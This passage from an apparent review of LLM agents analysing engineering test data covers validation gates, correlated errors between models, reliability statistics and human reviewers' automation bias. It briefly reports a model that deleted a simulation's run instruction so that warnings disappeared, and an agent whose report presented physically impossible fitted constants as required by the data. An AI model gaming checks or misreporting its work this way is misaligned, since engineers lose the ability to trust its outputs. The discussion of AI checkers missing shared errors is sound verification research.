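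The physical plausibility check is loose. One of its rules requires the response limit to be more than 1 and at most 20 times the highest input level, so with an input of 8 g, any limit above 8 g and up to 160 g passes. If the correct limit is 65 g, the check rejects 650 g but accepts 56 g, although swapping two digits is an easy mistake to make.

Values can obey the laws of physics and still describe the wrong test. In one simulation by Taverniers and colleagues, the request was to inject 2 kilograms of carbon dioxide per second for 1,460 days and then stop. The model's files specified 5 or 10 kilograms per second and never stopped the injection. The mass-balance check passed because the simulated rock contained exactly as much gas as the well had injected. Only a comparison with the request could reveal the error. Similarly, an average pump pressure can pass every physical check even though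 the criterion concerns the minimum.

The models made one real error in a field that the calculation used. In the version with new wording, the records gave accelerations in metres per second squared, and Qwen-plus copied the numbers but labelled them g. This made every level 9.81 times too high, so 8 g became 78.5 g. Five of the six gates rejected the result. Without them, the analysis would have finished with about 24% more unnecessary notching than the reference run.

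The software then queried Qwen-plus again, but only for the fields that had failed and with only the relevant part of the records. The second answer was right. Keeping the repair this narrow is sensible. During development, Taverniers and colleagues let a model rewrite a whole input file to remove some warnings. The model also deleted the instruction that ran the simulation, so the warnings disappeared and the simulator did nothing.

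### Why quotes expose invention and a second model exposes omission

If a model invents a value, a simple text search will reveal that it has no genuine sentence to quote. The search won't detect omissions, however. The solar array was tested along three axes, and a model that lists only two can still quote the records accurately for both. To detect the missing axis, the software needs to compare this list with a second one, which the other model provides.

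Wu and colleagues confirmed this by turning gates off. Without the measurement files, and when they accepted a value if either the quote or the second model supported it, two of the 16 errors got through. One was the missing axis and the other was a list with one aborted run instead of two.

A model can also use a genuine quote to support a wrong claim. The records give 65 g as the response limit, but Qwen-plus repeatedly entered it as the threshold at which the test system aborts a run. The measurement files show abort lines at about 82 g and 130 g. The general quote check accepted the entry because the quoted sentence contains "65 g". To reject it, the researchers needed a special rule that looked for words about aborting, which they wrote after seeing the error.

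Strict quote checks also have a drawback: 53 of the 61 fields they emptied had been correct. Often the model had shortened a quote or left out the part with the number.

Comparing two models has a different weakness, because the models may share a mistake. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express the risk with a standard formula. If two models are wrong at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then both are wrong together at this rate:

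p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose each model misreads 5% of the values. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.25% of values. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of about 0.25 between models judging whether statements were true. With that correlation, both would be wrong on about 1.4% of values, nearly six times as many.

The gate would catch the error if two models misread a number differently, but it could miss the error if they misread it the same way. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of tests and 42% on another. The overlap was greater for more accurate models, so better models will not necessarily solve the problem.

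Choosing models from different developers may not help much either. When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' judgements from their internal activity, both models in a pair accepted 8.9% of the false statements if they came from different families, and 9.8% if they came from the same family. When they read the activity another way, the rate was higher for pairs from different families. These tests used true-or-false statements, not engineering records, so the rates will be different for test data.

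The second model's role also matters. Wu and colleagues had each model review the other's work. DeepSeek found five of Qwen-plus's seven errors and raised no false alarms. Qwen-plus found neither of DeepSeek's two errors and wrongly flagged 13 correct fields. In the final system, both models therefore read the records separately, and a program compares the results.

### How much the perfect scores prove

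With all the gates and repairs in place, all 20 configurations gave exactly the same notching decisions as the reference. The gates also stopped all 17 errors (one real and 16 deliberate) in fields that the calculation used. Without the gates, the analysis would have run with 16 of these 17 errors. It could not have processed the other one, a limit without a unit.

The 20 configurations all describe the same test campaign, so they provide little evidence of how the system would perform on another product or another company's records. The gates and repairs also made a real difference to only one configuration. Without them, 16 already matched the reference exactly and three differed only by rounding.

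The deliberate errors were easier to catch than many real ones would be. Wu and colleagues changed values in DeepSeek's output but left the original quotes and Qwen-plus's output alone, so almost any change was bound to conflict with both. With a real error, a model may misread the same sentence it quotes, and a second model may misread it too. The experiment includes no case in which both models make the same error in a field that the calculation uses.

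Five of the 16 errors changed the notching by an amount that rounds to zero. Three would have left the hardware underprotected: a limit ten times too high, a limit with the wrong unit, and the missing axis.

The gates missed some errors in the fields used only for checking. DeepSeek left entries out of three lists of sensor directions, and the final system flagged none of these lists. The omissions did no harm because the calculation did not use the lists, but they show that omissions can get past six gates.

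The number of false stops depended on how the gates were combined. The default rule requires the two models to agree and uses the measurement files to settle disagreements. It stopped none of 23 correct configurations, some of which were outputs from before the repairs. A stricter rule, which required both the quote check and the comparison of models to pass, stopped four of the 23. Under the default rule, the software also flagged 12 checking fields in eight configurations without stopping the analysis. All the flags were for Qwen-plus, mostly for its abort threshold.

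The reference is open to some doubt. Wu and colleagues prepared it with the help of a coding agent, and a second agent then annotated the records independently. The two agreed on all 76 fields, but two agents can share a misreading (see the formula in the previous section), and no group of human experts annotated the records separately. The reference is more credible because it passed 51 automatic checks against the records and the measurement files, and because it reproduced the dataset from the earlier analysis, in which the conditions were written into the code.

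The researchers also developed and tested the gates on the same campaign. They added the rounding rule after inspecting the outputs it was meant to correct, though they settled the design of the repairs before trying them on three of the five versions of the records. The sensible next test would use a campaign that nobody had looked at while building the gates.

The model calls for the whole study cost about 15 US cents. The main expense is engineering time, because someone has to decide which fields matter and write the checks for each. This work is easiest to justify for satellites built in series, where the same analysis recurs. Writing checks in advance would be much harder for the investigation of an unfamiliar failure.

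### Checking the numbers in a written summary

Even if every calculation is right, an LLM can attach a number to the wrong thing when it writes up the results. In the second pump's comparison, the figure in "the average was 52.1 bar in campaign B" is real but belongs to campaign A.

An automatic check can look for each number in the results file, but it may accept a number taken from the wrong result. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined 256 numerical claims in papers written by AI research agents, which is a similar task in a different field. About four out of five unsupported numbers did exist in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, measure or run. Looking for the number in the files accepted 87% to 95% of these misplaced values.

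Wu and colleagues checked an optional summary of the notching results with a program that identified the wing, axis and quantity each number referred to and compared the number with the corresponding cell of the results table. All 36 numbers in each model's summary were right. They then swapped numbers to create 30 errors in each summary. The program found all of them, while a check that only looked for each number anywhere in the table found none.

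This was possible because the models had instructions to write one clause for each wing and axis and to name the units. When they wrote more freely, the program could match only 23 of 33 numbers in one summary and 11 of 27 in the other. A company that wants to check its reports automatically may have to accept rather monotonous prose.

For text without such a fixed form, Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a more cautious checker. It confirmed about a quarter of the claims, and human reviewers agreed with 78 of the 85 confirmations. Most of the claims it could not confirm were also correct, so a person should review a number that fails the check before it is treated as an error. None of these checkers detects omissions in a summary.

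### Predicting a curve directly

Wu and colleagues also tested whether the LLMs could replace the prediction program. They gave each model the response curve from the gentle sweep as 48 numbers, sometimes with four examples from the other wing, and asked it to predict the curve at full level. The table gives the prediction errors on a logarithmic scale, where 0.1 means an error of about 26%.

| Method | Error on one wing | Error on the other wing |
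|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, no examples | 0.104 | 0.187 |
| DeepSeek, four examples | 0.109 | 0.216 |
| Qwen-plus, no examples | 0.106 | 0.193 |
| Qwen-plus, four examples | 0.270 | 0.314 |
| Assuming the response grows in proportion to the input | 0.102 | 0.186 |
| Small neural network | 0.085 | 0.155 |

Without examples, the LLMs practically copied the curve they were given, which amounts to assuming that the response grows in proportion. With examples they did no better, and Qwen-plus sometimes returned 47 or 49 numbers instead of 48.

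Copying the curve misses the main physical effect. The structure softens as the shaking gets stronger, so the resonances usually move to slightly lower frequencies. The neural network is built to account for this effect by predicting how far to shift and weaken the measured curve. Compared with proportional scaling plus a safety margin, it reduced unnecessary notching by 86% to 89%. That comparison did not include the LLMs, and on one wing a simpler statistical model did better than the network. The LLMs had to write the numbers without running any code, so an agent that could build its own physical model might do better.

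### Load data at GKN Aerospace

The agent at GKN Aerospace had much more freedom than the models in the vibration study. It read the company's written procedure, worked out the steps and wrote a script that prepared the loads and called the company's own tool. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues tested it in early 2026 on the structure at the rear of a jet engine's turbine, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the model.

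Besides the three changes described earlier (new names, imperial units and a correction factor of 1.04), the engine manufacturer's data came in a new file format. Only the units and the factor could have caused silent errors. The agent noticed all four changes while reading the files and included them in a seven-step plan.

Two engineers tried the system. One, who was used to working with agents, approved the plan, let the agent do the whole task, and inspected the script and results at the end. The other, who had no such experience, asked the agent to work one step at a time, first reading the inputs and then processing a single load case. Both ended up with the same load files and summary tables. Neither engineer had to deal with a wrong answer from the agent, so the trial does not show which style of supervision is better at catching one.

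The researchers then ran the agent ten more times, unchanged. A program compared the loads with a reference, and the same model, Opus 4.6, checked that the script handled the four changes. An expert reviewed the model's verdicts by hand and agreed with all of them. All ten runs passed, which meets the study's own recommendation under the pass^k measure, where all k runs must succeed.

The reference was the output that the first engineer had produced with the agent and that a company expert had checked independently. If the expert had missed a subtle mistake by the agent, ten repetitions of that mistake would have counted as ten successes. A reference that an engineer calculated without the agent would have been stronger evidence.

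The test also had only one task, with good written instructions. The task description gave the factor of 1.04, so the runs do not show whether the agent would question a delivery that lacked the factor. While developing the system, the researchers found that the company's procedure left out steps that experienced engineers knew from memory, and these had to be added. A company with less complete procedures should expect worse results.

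Pradas-Gómez and colleagues derive twelve requirements for such systems from earlier research and from safety guidance.

| Requirement | What it means |
|---|---|
| Inspectability | Engineers and auditors can read the prompts, plans, tool calls and intermediate files |
| Reproducibility | Fixed, logged versions of the model, prompt and tools make it possible to repeat a run or explain a difference |
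| Deterministic calculation | Verified tools do the engineering calculations, while the LLM plans and writes code |
| Traceability | Every file has a link to the step that produced it |
| Data governance | The flow of data complies with confidentiality, export and privacy rules |
| Human oversight | Engineers review the plans and sign off the outputs |
| Robustness | The agent copes with routine changes in formats, units, names and methods |
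| Observability | Records of model and tool calls are detailed enough to diagnose a failure |
| Minimal coupling | The links to tools are simple, and engineers can read and run the generated code |
| Repeated evaluation | The agent passes repeated runs on selected cases, with more runs for riskier uses |
| Change control | Any change to the model, prompt, tools or procedure triggers the same tests again |
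| Documentation quality | The procedures are clear enough for an agent to follow |

The requirement for deterministic calculation is harder to meet than it looks, because the agent's script did some of the calculation, converting the units and applying the factor of 1.04 before the verified tool ran. Such a script gives the same output every time, but nobody has verified it in advance. If it applied the factor after selecting the worst load cases instead of before, it could leave out a case that the correction would have made critical. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that code for physical simulations can run successfully and give plausible results while performing the wrong computation.

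GKN could reduce this risk by moving the unit conversion and the correction into its verified tool. The agent would then supply only the unit system and the factor, and gates like those in the vibration study could check both. The system would lose some of the flexibility that made an agent attractive, because GKN would have to write new code for any change that nobody had foreseen.

### Correct calculations and wrong causes

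A program could check the notching decisions and the load files against references. Neither study had a model diagnose the cause of a failure, for which there is seldom a reference. A diagnosis can be wrong even when it agrees with every measurement.

In *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models*, Frochte and Schmidt (2026) gave agents a description of a battery-powered motor and measurements from it, and asked for a simulation built from standard components. One agent's simulation matched all the data almost to within sensor noise, including data the agent had not received. But in one experiment the simulated motor took in 31.4 kilojoules of electrical energy and delivered 59.2 kilojoules of mechanical energy, which is impossible.

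In a motor of this type, a single constant determines both the voltage the motor generates as it turns and the torque it produces, but the agent had fitted two separate constants. Errors elsewhere in the simulation compensated for the difference, so the current and speed were still correct. More measurements of the same kind would not have revealed the problem, but a simple energy balance did. The agent mentioned the two constants in its report but presented them as required by the data.

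An energy balance can rule out an impossible explanation but cannot show which of two possible ones is correct. Simulations of the same motor fitted the measurements with two different mechanisms for the energy losses. The falling pressure in the first pump's second campaign is also ambiguous, because a leaking seal and a worn impeller could produce the same 12 readings. To tell them apart, engineers need to open the pump or find evidence that would differ between the two faults, such as the amount of water leaking past the seal.

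The agents also handed over work that failed a check they could have done themselves. Among the models capable of a good fit, 39 of 58 failed runs missed the required accuracy even on the data the agent had used for fitting. The task description gave the noise level but did not say how close a fit had to be. When Frochte and Schmidt stated a threshold in a follow-up, the agents compared their results with it and more of them passed. An engineer who asks an agent for an analysis should therefore include the acceptance limit in the request.

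### Logs, permissions and confidential data

An investigator can find out how a wrong value arose only if the system has kept a record. The GKN design saves each script next to its inputs and outputs, and logs the messages, tool calls and results. Wu and colleagues store every model response and rerun the analysis from the stored copies. The copies are necessary because Qwen-plus changed one or two of its 76 fields on some repeated requests, even at temperature 0. The two models were also available only under names that their providers can redirect to newer versions, which conflicts with GKN's requirement for reproducibility.

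Logs are also useful during normal work. At Westermo, Jansson and colleagues used them to spot agents that repeated the same tool call or made no progress towards a report.

Westermo's agent had tools for retrieving test information and logs, but no tools for altering records. GKN's agent has to create files, and its design limits where its tools can write. An agent that runs its own scripts needs the same limit on its user account, because a script can change anything the account can. The original measurements are safest where the account has read-only access.

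Test records are often confidential, and some fall under export controls. Westermo chose Microsoft's Azure service to meet its data protection requirements. The vibration study's records went to two public services run by companies in China, and the publication omits the names of the satellite and the organisations. Logs contain much of the same data as the records, so they need the same protection. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues point out that a company has to consider this before sending logs to an outside monitoring service.

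A company can avoid sending its data out by running a model on its own computers. The smallest openly available model in Frochte and Schmidt's experiments could run this way. Once the builder of a real switching magnet had briefed it fully, every run produced a simulation that the builder could assess. This is a much lower standard than a correct simulation, and the perfect scores in the vibration and GKN studies came from other models. A company that switches to a local model would therefore have to repeat the tests.

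## How much testing would justify trust

GKN's agent passed all ten of its repeated runs, but an agent that fails a quarter of its runs would also have about a 1 in 18 chance of passing ten in a row.

The pass^k measure used at GKN comes from a benchmark of customer service agents, *τ-bench*, by Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024). It requires all k runs to succeed, whereas pass@k, which programmers had used more often, requires only one. Suppose an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs on a task, and k is 3. The estimate of pass@3 is 100%, because any three of the runs include at least one success. The estimate of pass^3 is the share of all possible groups of three runs that contain no failure:

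C(8,3) / C(10,3) = 56 / 120 = 47%

C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. Pass@k suits a programmer who can try several versions of the code and keep one that works. An engineer who relies on an agent after every test needs it to be right every time, which is what pass^k measures.

### What a run of passes supports

Suppose the agent's true success rate is p and the runs are independent. The chance of k successes in a row is then p^k. To find the lowest believable value of p, statisticians look for the rate at which such a streak would have only a 5% chance:

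p^k = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/k)

If the true success rate were below 0.05^(1/k), a streak of k successes would have less than a 5% chance of occurring. The team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is at least 0.05^(1/k).

| Passes in a row, with no failures | True success rate is at least |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |
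| 2,995 | 99.9% |

For long streaks there is a shortcut: the failure rate is at most about 3/k.

The team must fix the number of runs in advance and count every failure. An agent with a true success rate of 74% has only a 5% chance of succeeding in all ten runs of a batch, but a team that tries ten batches has a 40% chance of getting at least one with no failures. A single failure also raises the number of runs needed to support a 99% success rate from 299 to 473.

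A similar method, the Clopper-Pearson interval, handles mixed results such as the 10 correct causes out of 15 at Alstom. It gives a 95% interval of 38% to 88% for the model's true accuracy. A model with a true accuracy of 38% would get 10 or more right only 2.5% of the time, and one with a true accuracy of 88% would get 10 or fewer right only 2.5% of the time. Simpler approximations give a slightly narrower range of about 40% to 85%.

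### The comparison with material strength

Pradas-Gómez and colleagues compare these figures with how aerospace engineers set design values for material strength. The US airworthiness rule, eCFR's *Material strength properties and material design values*, requires 99% probability with 95% confidence (called A-basis) where the failure of a single member would make a component lose its structural integrity. Where other members would safely take over the load, it requires 90% probability with 95% confidence (B-basis). Nettles, of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, describes an A-basis value as a strength at which only 1 in 100 specimens will fail.

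By this standard, an agent would need 299 passes in a row for A-basis and 29 for B-basis. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues recommend only three during development and at least ten for deployment, with more for critical or autonomous uses. They accept the lower numbers because an engineer still reviews the output. That is defensible when the agent only advises. If its report replaces a check, ten passes are far too few, because they show a success rate of only 74% or more at the same confidence level.

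In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) also argue that the requirement should rise with the agent's autonomy. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest, they write, may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works alone.

The comparison with materials somewhat favors agents. Aircraft designers apply a safety factor to the loads, so a part slightly weaker than its design value will usually survive, but there is no such margin for a wrong pressure in a test report.

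The rule also makes an exception that lets designers use a higher strength value if they test a specimen of each item before using it. A similar exception could be useful for agents, because a team that independently checks every report does not need to rely as heavily on the agent's past success rate.

### Repeated runs and new cases

Ten runs on one case show how much the agent's results vary on that case, but not how well it will do on a different one. GKN's ten passes support a success rate of at least 74% on a single task. An agent that cannot distinguish gauge pressure from absolute pressure can still pass every run of a task that uses only one of them.

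Early results from τ-bench show how much tasks can differ in difficulty. GPT-4o passed about 61% of retail tasks in a single run, and about 25% eight times out of eight. If every task had been equally difficult, it would have passed only 0.61⁸, or about 2%, all eight times. The agent must therefore have passed some tasks nearly every time and failed others nearly every time. GPT-4o is outdated, but much newer models show the same pattern.

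In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents diagnose 90 failures in cloud software, three times each. Two agents based on GPT-6 Luna, one of them OpenAI's Codex, were right in some runs and wrong in others on about a third of the cases. Codex's score for a single run over all 90 ranged from 62% to 76%. With the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol, results were mixed in only 7% to 8% of cases. Most of Sol's errors must therefore have come from cases it got wrong all three times. As models improve, repeating a case will reveal fewer of their mistakes.

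Running the agent once on each of many different cases, drawn at random from the work it will do, gives a better estimate of its success rate on future work. The bound then covers variation between cases as well as between runs. At Westermo's rate of about 7 US cents and 40 seconds per report, 299 reports would cost about $21 and take a little over three hours. Finding 299 failed tests with a confirmed cause is much harder and is the main obstacle to a 99% claim.

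The test should also vary the wording of the request. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) points out that an agent can be consistent under ideal conditions and still fail when a user rephrases the task or adds irrelevant details. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, the newest being GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on customer service and general assistant tasks. Most models handled tool timeouts and errors well, but many were sensitive to harmless changes of wording. For the pump, a team could ask the same question as "Has the outlet pressure dropped?" and "Compare the outlet pressures of the two campaigns", and require the same figures both times.

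The reference answers need checking too. An audit found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. The models' accuracy was considerably higher on those 26 tasks than on the full set.

### Rare and severe failures

A random sample of past tests will contain few of the failures that matter most. If one test in 200 has a severe fault, a sample of 100 has a 61% chance of containing none. Even in a larger sample, average accuracy can be misleading, because an agent could miss all ten severe faults in 200 cases and still score 95%.

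A team should therefore select severe cases separately and include more of them than would occur in practice. The selection could follow Bi and colleagues, who first took a minimum number of cases from each scenario, then added others to vary the type of fault and the kinds of data available. For test-bench data, the team could group cases into sensor faults, set-up mistakes, gradual wear, sudden failures and passed tests with an anomaly. Where the archive lacks cases, the team can create them by introducing faults into a rig.

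The evaluation should then report each group separately. Suppose an agent gets 98 of 100 routine cases right and 80 of 100 severe ones. If routine cases outnumber severe ones 199 to 1 in practice, its overall accuracy is 97.9%. That is the right figure for planning the workload, but the 80% matters for safety. To support a claim of 95% accuracy on severe faults, the agent would need to pass 59 different severe cases in a row, however well it did on the rest. Rabanser and colleagues leave harmful actions out of their overall reliability score for a similar reason, because an average could hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

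### How many errors get through

Other checks can catch an agent's mistake before it affects a decision. As an invented example, suppose an agent writes 1,000 reports a year and 30 of them (3%) are materially wrong, meaning that the error could change a decision. A reviewer catches 70% of the wrong reports and an automatic gate catches 90%.

| Checks | Wrong reports that escape per year |
|---|---|
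| Reviewer only | 30 × 0.3 = 9 |
| Gate only | 30 × 0.1 = 3 |
| Both, failing independently | 30 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.9 |
| Both, with a correlation of 0.25 between their misses | 1.9 |
| Both, if the reviewer misses whatever the gate misses | 3 |

The correlation of 0.25 is an illustrative value, taken from the average that Gorbett and colleagues measured between language models. They also set out the general limits on how much two checkers' misses can overlap. Two checkers together can never miss more errors than the better one misses alone, which gives the 3 in the last row, and they miss none if the reviewer catches everything the gate missed.

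In test data analysis, the errors a reviewer misses are unlikely to be fully independent of those the gate misses. A gate usually compares numbers with the measurement files, so the errors it misses tend to be omitted notes and unsupported causes. A reviewer who reads only the report will also have trouble spotting these. Reading the technician's notes would do more good than rechecking figures the gate has already checked.

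Even 0.9 is only an average. It means there is about a 60% chance that at least one wrong report escapes during the year.

The team also needs evidence for the numbers it enters in the calculation. Showing that the error rate is at most 3% requires 99 correct reports in a row on varied cases. After ten correct reports, the true error rate could still be 26%. At that rate, 260 of 1,000 reports would be wrong, 78 of those would get past the reviewer, and 8 to 26 would get past both checks.

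The gate's catch rate has the same problem. The gate caught all 17 errors in the vibration study, but that result supports a catch rate of only 84%, even if those errors were a fair sample of real ones. A team can measure the gate's and the reviewer's catch rates, and how often both miss the same error, by planting known errors in reports before the gate and the reviewer check them. The team must remove every planted error before anyone uses the reports.

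### How often models make the same mistake

Models often fail on the same cases, so a second LLM used in place of the reviewer to save money could miss the first one's errors. Recent measurements of these shared failures come from law, mathematics and language tasks, so they don't show how often models would fail together on test records.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

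Adding more models does not eliminate shared errors. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 got the same 17 problems wrong (5.2%, with a 95% interval of 3.0% to 8.1%), so no vote among them could have produced the right answer to those problems. A statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted only about 2%. A team that measures how often two models fail together may therefore underestimate how often a whole panel does.

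Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculates how much a panel is really worth. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation φ, the number of effective independent votes is:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another. The average correlation between models was 0.39, so their nine votes were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When the models were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time. These items are harder to judge than a pressure reading, and the "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people, but the result is a good reason not to treat agreement among models as proof.

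Shared mistakes also distort tests in which an LLM grades the agent's answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that an LLM judge overestimates the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, because it accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. GKN used the same model as agent and judge, so its other two checks, by a program and an expert, were important.

A team without reference answers can still detect some of the errors that two models share. Gorbett and colleagues ask both models about a claim and its opposite, such as "the pressure was higher in campaign B" and "the pressure was lower in campaign B". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and if both models do this, they share an error. In the researchers' main comparison, this exposed 30% to 78% of the models' shared errors. The method cannot detect an error when both models accept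 the false claim and reject its opposite.

### When the agent changes

A test result applies only to the agent that was tested. The airworthiness rule requires strength values to be based on material that meets an approved specification. For an agent, the equivalent specification covers the model, the prompt, the tools and the documents it reads. This is why Pradas-Gómez and colleagues require change control.

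The requirement also applies to improved models. Bi and colleagues found that moving from Luna to Sol raised Codex's score by about 18 percentage points, but a higher average does not guarantee that the new model still solves every case the old one did. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

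The provider of a model accessed over the internet can also redirect the model's name to a newer version without any action by the team, as could have happened in the vibration study. The team's settings would look the same, but its test results would apply to a model it no longer uses. If the provider offers a fixed, dated version, the team should use it and plan a new evaluation before the provider withdraws it.

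The team can run a small set of known cases every day to detect updates that make the agent less reliable. If an update lowers the success rate from 99% to 90%, a set of 20 cases has an 88% chance of showing at least one failure. An unchanged agent, still at 99%, would also fail at least one case on 18% of days, so a failure should lead to a larger test. Until that test is finished, nobody should use the agent's new reports in place of a check.

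Software teams deal with changes through regression tests, which check that whatever worked before still works. Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026), in *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, describe how engineers at BMW and Amazon Web Services adapted the method:

1. The software records a trace, a log of every model call and tool call in a run.
2. Small programs called assertions compare the trace with the expected behaviour. For the pump, an assertion could require the query for each campaign to return 12 rows.
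3. For some tests, a mock replaces the LLM and always gives the same prepared reply. A mock could request only the first ten rows, and the test would pass if the gate stopped the analysis.
4. The tests run automatically after each change, starting with single components and ending with the complete agent. If an assertion fails, the new version does not go into use.

Tests that replace the model with a mock are fast and repeatable, and they show whether the gates still work, but they cannot show how a new model behaves. To find that out, the team has to run the real model on its test cases several times.

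It should then compare the old and new versions case by case. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) recommends paired statistical tests for this, because a pass^k average does not show which tasks got better or worse. Suppose the new version falls from ten passes out of ten to five on cases with a sensor dropout, and improves by the same amount on cases with a wrong setting. The average stays the same, but the agent has become unreliable at detecting lost data.

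Regression cases gradually become less useful for measuring accuracy, because the developers adjust the prompt until the agent passes them. A second set of cases that the developers never see gives a fairer estimate.

### Whether people meet the same standard

An engineer might reasonably object that nobody asks a human analyst for 299 correct reports in a row. A company that demands that an agent be right 99% of the time could end up keeping a manual process that is right less often. The trials at Alstom, Westermo and GKN did not measure how often engineers make mistakes doing the same work unaided. The ABB experts disagreed about the causes of robot faults, which suggests that the human error rate in diagnosis may be well above zero.

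Pradas-Gómez and colleagues propose a controlled study that would compare engineers' accuracy, speed and confidence with and without an agent. A company can make a simpler comparison by giving the same cases to engineers and to the agent. Someone who does not know which answers came from the agent then marks them all against the confirmed results. If the agent makes fewer mistakes than the engineers on both routine and severe cases, its failure to reach 99% is a weak reason to keep the manual process.

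But an agent can be riskier than a group of engineers with the same error rate. Different people make more varied mistakes than different models do. By Kohli's measure, human annotators provided the equivalent of 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, against 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, while the typical figure for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. If one engineer in a team of ten confuses gauge and absolute pressure, a colleague has a good chance of noticing that the results don't match. A single agent writing all the reports can make the same mistake in every one, in which case comparing their results would not reveal it.

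## Studies of engineers reviewing AI output

The previous section's example assumed that a reviewer catches 70% of wrong reports, which is an invented figure. No one seems to have published a measurement of this rate for engineers who review an agent's reports on safety-critical test data. The nearest evidence comes from a small study at Volvo Cars, trials with doctors, and experiments in which people checked data analyses written by AI.

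### Eight testers at Volvo Cars

*From Logs to Lessons* (Ekström, Rhedin Stam and colleagues, 2026) studied eight testers at Volvo Cars who investigate failed tests every day. Testers there read the logs, work out roughly where the fault lies, and send a fault report to the right development team. The logs can reach several gigabytes, so testers usually search them by keyword.

The company's summary tool cuts a log into chunks that fit GPT-4o's context window. The model summarises each chunk separately and then merges the summaries. It never processes two chunks of the original log together, so the tool could easily miss a link between an early event and a late one.

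The researchers used real failures. When a test failed, a tester booked a session before starting work on the fault. Two testers with the same speciality then worked on it separately, one with summaries and one without. The study covered five faults, with logs of 8 to 727 megabytes, in ten sessions. One pair took two of the faults and swapped roles for the second. After up to an hour of work, each tester rated the workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire with scales from 0 to 100. The table gives the median ratings.

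| | With summaries | Without summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Overall workload | 63.0 | 58.5 |
| Mental demand | 80 | 70 |
| Time pressure | 40 | 30 |
| Effort | 65 | 30 |
| Frustration | 20 | 30 |
| Own performance | 70 | 70 |

With only five sessions in each column, the sample is too small for statistical tests, and one unusual tester can shift a median substantially. Still, the summaries did not clearly reduce the workload. One likely reason is that testers had to read the summary as well as the log. Most looked at the summary only near the start, and some went straight to the log and needed a reminder that the summary existed. The summaries also contained a lot of irrelevant detail because they covered whole logs unfiltered. Testers who asked for a new, filtered summary found it more useful.

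Participants thought they lost little when a summary was bad. One said that if it wasn't good, "then I need to do my job anyway." This view holds only if the tester can tell that the summary is bad. Another tester, with 13 years of fault-finding experience, noticed that the tool had described normal behaviour as a problem, and thought someone who did not recognise the behaviour as normal might be misled.

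The same tester expected to start drafting a fault report within about ten minutes if an entry was marked "fatal" in both the log and the summary, but also complained that entries marked "fatal" often are not fatal. The summary may repeat a wrong label from the log, so a match between the two does not confirm that the label is correct.

Ekström and colleagues did not measure how many of the summaries' errors the testers noticed, so evidence on this has to come from other fields.

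### Two kinds of error

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output because a machine produced it, or to miss what the machine missed. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no prompt.

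Both kinds of error could occur with the first pump report. An engineer would make the first by repeating its figure of 50.7 bar with the twelve pressure files open on the screen, and the second by never opening the technician's notes because the report mentions no alarm.

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation. In the late 1990s, the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues gave people simulated flight tasks with a monitoring aid that was reliable but not perfect. Participants missed events that the aid failed to announce, and followed its wrong directions even when other instruments contradicted them. In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they attributed the bias to limited attention, which people direct away from a job that a machine seems to be handling. If that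 is right, telling reviewers to be careful will not help much.

Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The experiment did not involve an LLM, but engineers may develop the same kind of trust in one if their company starts with easy test reports before moving to difficult ones.

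### Doctors with deliberately wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports one of medicine's randomised trials with LLMs, in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the researchers put serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

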